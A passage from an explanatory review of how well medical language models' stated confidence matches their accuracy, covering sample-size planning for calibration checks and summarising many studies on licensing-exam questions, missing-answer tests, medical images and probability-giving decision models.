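A tester who prefers the ordinary ECE can simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same bins and cases, then check whether the real model's ECE is higher than chance would produce. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test of this kind and found that with fewer than 500 samples it reliably detected only calibration errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 samples.

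### Planning a better check

The simplest improvement is to run 250 distinct cases once instead of 50 cases five times, which takes the same number of model answers. The narrower of the two intervals in the table above would then be the right one. The curriculum version would again give about 43 "high" answers, but each would come from a different patient, and the interval for an accuracy of 82% would be 68–91%.

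To estimate the accuracy of "high" within d either side, a tester needs about

cases = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / (d² × s)

where a is the expected accuracy of "high" and s is its expected share of answers. The next table uses the curriculum version's values, 82.2% and 17.2%. This is the textbook formula rearranged, which is adequate for planning, but the tester should still report a Wilson or Bayesian interval afterwards.

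| Cases | Runs per case | Expected "high" answers | Margin for the accuracy of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 43 | ±11 to ±26 points |
| 250 | 1 | 43 | ±11 points |
| 897 | 1 | 154 | ±6 points |
| 1,300 | 1 | 224 | ±5 points |
| 3,600 | 1 | 619 | ±3 points |

Running all 897 cases would also narrow the interval for an Overconfidence Error of 3.1% to about 2.1–4.4%. Measuring the accuracy of "high" to within ±5 points would take more cases than the official test set contains. Some could come from MedFound, a separate collection of real clinical cases on which Zhan and colleagues also tested their models. However, mixing the two sets would change the difficulty of the test, and therefore the accuracy measured for each confidence word.

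These numbers may be optimistic if the 50 cases were easier than average. The earlier projection, based on the full set's accuracy of 29%, was that about 14% of answers would be "high" and 76% of those would be right. The 897 cases would then give a margin of about ±7 points, and a margin of ±5 points would require about 2,000 cases.

For a comparison of two models, Miller's formula gives the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level as 2.8 times the standard error of the paired difference. For the accuracy of Zhan and colleagues' two versions, the published interval implies that this smallest difference is about 2 percentage points with 897 cases, 4 with 250 and 8 with 50, at one answer per case. Comparing the "high" bins with the same precision requires many more cases because most answers fall outside them.

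Distinct cases can still be related, for example if they come from the same specialty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required sample size by a design effect based on the correlation between the paired differences within a group. Its example is a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.001 would nearly double the number of questions needed.

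A tester can also measure how often the confidence word changes for the same patient by running every case once and then running a random 50 of them four more times. In a check with 897 cases, this would add 200 answers, or about 22%.

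## What larger studies of medical models have found

Most large studies of medical models measure confidence as a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives or as a probability read from its output. Few of them test words such as "low" and "high". A tester can sort the numbers into bins and do the same arithmetic as for words, but a result for a model's numbers may not hold for its words.

### Confidence in words

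*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) comes closest to the three-bin test. It compares two systems, Direct and PsyCIDRA, whose psychiatric reports rank the possible diagnoses and include a confidence word. A report counted as right only if its top diagnosis matched the reference code exactly. The intervals here are Wilson intervals.

| System | Word | Reports | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
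|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | High | 46 | 31 | 67% | 53–79% |
| PsyCIDRA | High | 5 | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| PsyCIDRA | Moderate | 60 | 41 | 68% | 56–79% |

Direct's "high" and PsyCIDRA's "moderate" had almost the same accuracy, so a doctor who switched between the systems would have to relearn what the words mean. PsyCIDRA's "high" reports were all correct, but there were only five of them. Its 19 mistakes under "moderate" would not count towards the Overconfidence Error.

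*Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging* reports a more encouraging result on an easier task. GPT models checked written imaging reports for fatty liver and rated their confidence from 1 ("not confident at all") to 4 ("very confident"). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both right more than 96% of the time. GPT-4's confidence averaged 3.9 overall but only 3 on its 34 wrong labels. GPT-3.5's averaged 2.9 overall and 3 on its 76 wrong labels, so it was no lower when the model was wrong. The evidence in favour of GPT-4 is weak because its wrong labels came from only four reports, each mislabelled in an average of 8.5 repeated runs.

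Lau and colleagues, who tested models on laboratory images, also explained the confidence levels in words, with the lowest meaning "essentially guessing". Still, no model got more than about 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

### A nursing exam with a cutoff at 8

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, gave four models 237 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 Chinese nurse licensing exam. The models explained each option, chose one and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues split the ratings into two bins, counting 8 or more as high. Their counts are enough to calculate each bin's accuracy and the Overconfidence Error.

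| Model | High-confidence answers (right) | Accuracy when high | Other answers (right) | Overconfidence Error | Wrong answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 222 (146) | 66% | 15 (5) | 32.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 232 (165) | 71% | 5 (1) | 28.3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 232 (199) | 86% | 5 (3) | 13.9% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 234 (204) | 87% | 3 (1) | 12.7% | 94% |

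(Sider Fusion is a browser tool that passes each question to one of several models.)

The models gave almost every answer a confidence of 8 or more, as the invented Model C did. Confidence was high for 88% to 94% of the wrong answers and 97% to nearly 100% of the right ones, so the AUROC from these two bins is only 0.52 to 0.54. The models' Overconfidence Errors differ mainly because some made more mistakes than others.

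Xu and colleagues seem to interpret their significance tests backwards. They treat a significant result as a sign of poor calibration, and suggest that DeepSeek V3 did better because its result was not significant (P = 0.16). But the test compares the share of right answers rated high with the share of wrong answers rated high. A model whose confidence is informative should show a difference, and DeepSeek V3 is the only model for which the study found no convincing evidence of a difference.

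### Percentages on exam questions

Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options of each question. The 1,965 questions covered five specialties but were only 655 licensing-exam questions, each worded three ways.

Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The gaps for individual models range from 0.6 to 5.4 points in the abstract, but from −1.9 to 5.9 in the paper's table, where four models, including GPT-3.5, were slightly more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points, while its confidence typically varied by about 15 points among right answers and among wrong ones. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.60.

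The less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 76%, whereas GPT-4o got 74% right with a mean confidence of 63%.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures of a model's confidence in the same answers. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The team also recorded the probability of the token for the chosen letter. For every model, the token probability predicted whether an answer was correct better than the stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70.

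For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, the published rates can be turned into two bins for each signal.

| GPT-4o's signal | Cutoff | Share above cutoff | Accuracy above | Accuracy below | Overconfidence Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 92 | 62% | 95% | 79% | 2.9% |
| Token probability | Nearly 100% | 72% | 98% | 66% | 1.4% |

Token probability put more answers in the upper bin, yet fewer of those answers were wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same questions they used to measure it, so both rows are somewhat optimistic. They also had to leave out Claude and Gemini because token probabilities weren't available for those models. The advantage of token probability varied by language. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

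Two other studies also found stated confidence unreliable. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 10 and found that mean confidence consistently exceeded mean accuracy. The team extracted 13,362 answers but only 12,307 confidence scores, so at least 1,055 answers had no usable score. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports a negative relationship between stated confidence and correctness.

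### Differences between specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on MedMCQA, the collection of Indian entrance-exam questions. Each model answered 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the 20 specialties.

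| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, so a hospital can't infer one from the other.

Part of every ECE in the table is due to chance, because each specialty's figure comes from only 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would still have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all 100 answers fell in one bin, and about 0.05 if they fell evenly into four. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is far too small to matter. GPT-4o's figure is too high for chance alone to explain.

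Boie and colleagues also averaged the ECE over the six models for each specialty. It ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Comparing only the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the true spread, and 0.041 is close to what chance would produce in a well-calibrated model. Skin also had the highest accuracy and social and preventive medicine the lowest. The team didn't control for difficulty, so the models may have stated similar confidence in both specialties but made more mistakes in social and preventive medicine. Whatever the cause, a doctor would see more confident mistakes in that specialty.

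However, their claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten is too strong. A model that always states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in 20 of its answers is wrong.

All the models that Omar and Bentegeac's team tested are now outdated, and newer versions have superseded the six in Boie's study as well.

### The dispute over MetaMedQA

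Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) drew the broadest negative conclusion in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, where metacognition means assessing one's own knowledge. They built MetaMedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, including some with no correct option and some that cannot be answered from the information given. They asked 12 models to answer the questions and give a confidence score. They report that all 12 failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and answered confidently even when the correct option was absent.

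*Jev in Medicine* (2026) quotes their figures for GPT-4o. The model was right on 73.3% of all questions, but recognised only 46.1% of those with a missing answer and 3.7% of those that were unanswerable.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It describes metacognition as several separate abilities, which a model can have to different degrees, and reports each one for two GPT models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions. Both models gave their confidence as a number.

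| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The small model, gpt-4.1-nano, fits Griot's description of a general lack of metacognition. That description is hard to reconcile with gpt-5.5's AUROC of 0.819, which means its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But gpt-5.5 still failed to recognize about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its mean confidence on wrong answers was high.

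The reanalysis undermines generalizing from Griot's 12 models to all language models, but it doesn't refute the results for those 12, which are all older than gpt-5.5. The reanalysis covers only two models from one company, so it's unclear how far the improvement extends.

Later models may not be much better at recognising unanswerable questions. *Jev in Medicine* compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. With GPT-6 Sol's reasoning off, it recognised 6.2 percentage points fewer of the unanswerable questions than Jev. With medium reasoning, the difference was 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

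### Missing and conflicting information

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, first unchanged and then with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They measured the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, which is the Overconfidence Error with a numerical cutoff.

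| Model | Overconfidence Error, original questions | Overconfidence Error, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 81%, 69% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 91%, 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% | 42.4% | 36.8% | 90%, 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 99%, 100% |

(The published figures for the fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, can't be right, because they include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers.)

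GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but only about 23% of its wrong choices had high confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that sent all answers below high confidence to a doctor would catch most of GPT-5's mistakes and fewer than a third of GPT-4o's.

Removing the correct answer from the options leaves all the clinical information in place, so a case can still be clear even though the right answer isn't listed. This may partly explain why models tended not to choose "insufficient information".

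In another part of the study, the team added warnings that details might be missing or ambiguous, but removed nothing. The models' confidence stayed steady, which the team regards as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems harsh, since the questions were as answerable as before. The strongest warning did reduce the Overconfidence Error, from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o.

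*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* varied the evidence in 45 synthetic patient descriptions and asked gpt-4.1-nano, using three prompts for each, to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression. The model's confidence fell by about five points when the description left out useful details, such as a relative's account or cognitive tests. It didn't fall measurably when the signs conflicted, although five of the model's seven mistakes were on those cases.

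The overall AUROC was 0.876, well above the 0.582 for the same model on MetaMedQA, but it is based on only seven mistakes. A few more mistakes could also change the study's ranking of other models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 with six mistakes, and gpt-5.5 made none, so its AUROC couldn't be calculated.

Ren and colleagues revealed each case in stages, from 1% of the information to all of it. They also proposed MedConf, a method that looks up the typical symptoms of the suggested disease. The model then sorts the patient's details into supporting, contradictory and missing evidence, and MedConf calculates confidence from that list. On synthetic patients with Llama-3.1, its AUROC was 0.129 higher on average than those of the 27 existing methods. This suggests that asking what is missing works better than asking only how sure the model is, at least for this older model.

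Two further studies looked at harder clinical tasks. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients with a brain haemorrhage would develop a dangerous loss of blood supply. Its mean stated confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 when it was right and 73.0 to 73.1 when it was wrong. About a quarter of predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, a lower share than among the rest. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. The most accurate models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse.

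### Medical images

The results from Senoglu and colleagues for MedGemma without extra training suggest that its stated confidence doesn't fall on harder questions, as it would if it reflected difficulty. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, because the ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals that limit.

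| Image questions | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 85% | 0.628 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 90% | 0.533 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 89% | 0.486 |

Accuracy fell by 47 points from the easiest set to the hardest. The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the mean confidence is uncertain. But an ECE of 0.656 with 23.8% accuracy is possible only if the model was very confident in most of its wrong answers. The AUROC also dropped to chance level on the hardest set.

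Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about radiology images. They measured confidence mainly by agreement among 20 answers. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 65% and mean confidence from 64% to 95%. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL was overconfident by 30 points in both its 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions.

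Byun and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a number. Averaged over the mid-sized models, the ECE of these numbers was 0.243 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and 0.419 on open ones. Platt scaling, a simple correction that fits a curve to answers people have already marked, reduced both to about 0.04. It left the AUROC unchanged, so the team also added a signal of whether an answer depended on the image, which they measured by altering the image and comparing the outputs. This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

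A model may also interpret the confidence scale differently from the tester. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* asked three models whether children's wrist X-rays showed a fracture and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the scale meant the chance of a fracture. Its mean confidence was 56 on right answers and 65 on wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Both models are outdated, but the ambiguity in the request could also affect newer ones.

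The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test on which the best model at first scored about 30%, compared with 83% for radiologists. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had outperformed radiologists in training. Open and specialised medical models scored much lower, and their wrong answers often had medium to high confidence.

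### Probabilities from decision models

Decision models like Jev give a probability with every answer, so users don't have to ask how confident they are. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 13 of these models on 1,273 US licensing-exam questions for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). The AUROCs ranged from 0.766 to 0.901, so all 13 models tended to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The next table covers five of the models and counts a probability of 0.90 or more as high confidence.

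| Model | Answers at 0.90 or more | Wrong | Error rate | Overconfidence Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 877 (69%) | 15 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Luna Decisions | 979 (77%) | 26 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Kev 4B | 199 (16%) | 6 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 (80%) | 110 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 (59%) | 96 | 12.8% | 7.5% |

Jev had the lowest error rate in the table and Solar Decide had the second highest, but the mean probability of their high-confidence answers was about 98% for both. Jev was right on 98% of those answers and Solar Decide on 89%. A hospital that replaced Jev with Solar Decide and kept the 0.90 cutoff would get about six times as many errors among the answers it accepted.

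Kev 4B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 models (67.7%) but also the lowest Overconfidence Error, because it rarely gave a probability of 0.90 or more.

The same question can also fall above the cutoff in one run and below it in another. Jev chose the same answer in all three runs on 98% of the questions, but gave that answer exactly the same probability on only 45%. The average change was about 1.5 percentage points, enough to move an answer from 0.89 to just above the 0.90 cutoff and let it skip a doctor's review.

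*MedJev* (2026) reports a similar test with images, in which the model's confidence was a probability rather than a word. The model answered 62.3% of 36,286 questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.062. On the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 92.7% of the time. As in the much smaller 50-case check, a small group of confident answers was far more accurate than the rest.

Freyer and colleagues also tested 15 configurations of text-generating models, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.9% of the questions correctly. They asked those models only for the letter of the answer, so the results don't measure stated confidence. The May 2026 figures for gpt-5.5 on MetaMedQA are among the most recent for a general-purpose model's stated confidence on medical questions, but they predate the GPT-6 models.

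### How doctors compare

Clinicians' confidence is also an imperfect guide to their accuracy. *Periodontal precision* asked dentists and dental students in Asian countries to classify cases of gum disease and rate their confidence. Those with higher mean confidence tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.37 among gum specialists, 0.28 among general dentists and 0.16 among undergraduate students, the last weak enough to be due to chance.

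Omar found the opposite among language models, where the more confident models tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.40). Both figures concern which person or model to trust, rather than which of their answers. The dentists' results are less reassuring about individual answers, because their average confidence varied little from case to case.

Doctors' words need checking too, since the radiologists in Wang's study were overconfident when they used high-certainty words. The medical students at University College London did better, but they had practised with feedback. None of the text-generating models in these larger studies had practised that way on the test material.

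Among the brain-haemorrhage patients who later developed the complication, the model rated the risk "low" for between 3.3% and 11.7%, depending on the stage of illness, compared with 11.7–15.0% and 16.7–23.3% for two intensive-care specialists. But the model rated the risk "low" in only 22% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists, and it also used that rating less often than they did for patients who stayed well. According to the study, the model gave false reassurance less often because it was more cautious, not because it was better at telling which patients would develop the complication.

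### What holds across designs and what depends on the dataset

In most of these studies, the models' stated confidence falls within a narrow range near the top of the scale, and some wrong answers have the same high confidence as right ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends much more on the test than stated confidence does, and even whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the test. Three models took two tests each.

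| Model | Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | Alzheimer-type disease or depression | 93.5% | 78.4% | −15 points |
| gpt-4.1-nano | MetaMedQA | 56.4% | 79.7% | +23 points |
| gpt-5.5 | Alzheimer-type disease or depression | 100% | 78.6% | −21 points |
| gpt-5.5 | MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 91.2% | +6 points |
| GPT-4o | Omar's questions | 73.8% | 63.0% | −11 points |
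| GPT-4o | Tahermazandarani's original questions | 78.4% | 90.9% | +13 points |

The accuracy of gpt-4.1-nano fell by 37 points between its two tests, but its mean confidence rose by one point. The confidence of gpt-5.5 was 13 points higher on the test where it made more mistakes. Both models would seem underconfident from the first test alone and overconfident from the second. Confidence that doesn't fall when accuracy does may also explain the differences between specialties in Boie's study and between MedGemma's three sets of images.

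The way each study asked for confidence probably explains GPT-4o's reversal. Omar had the model divide 100% among four options, so raising its confidence in one meant lowering it in another, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for a single number. Difficulty can't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's accuracy was similar on both tests. But the questions also differed, so a firm answer would require testing both requests on the same model with the same questions.
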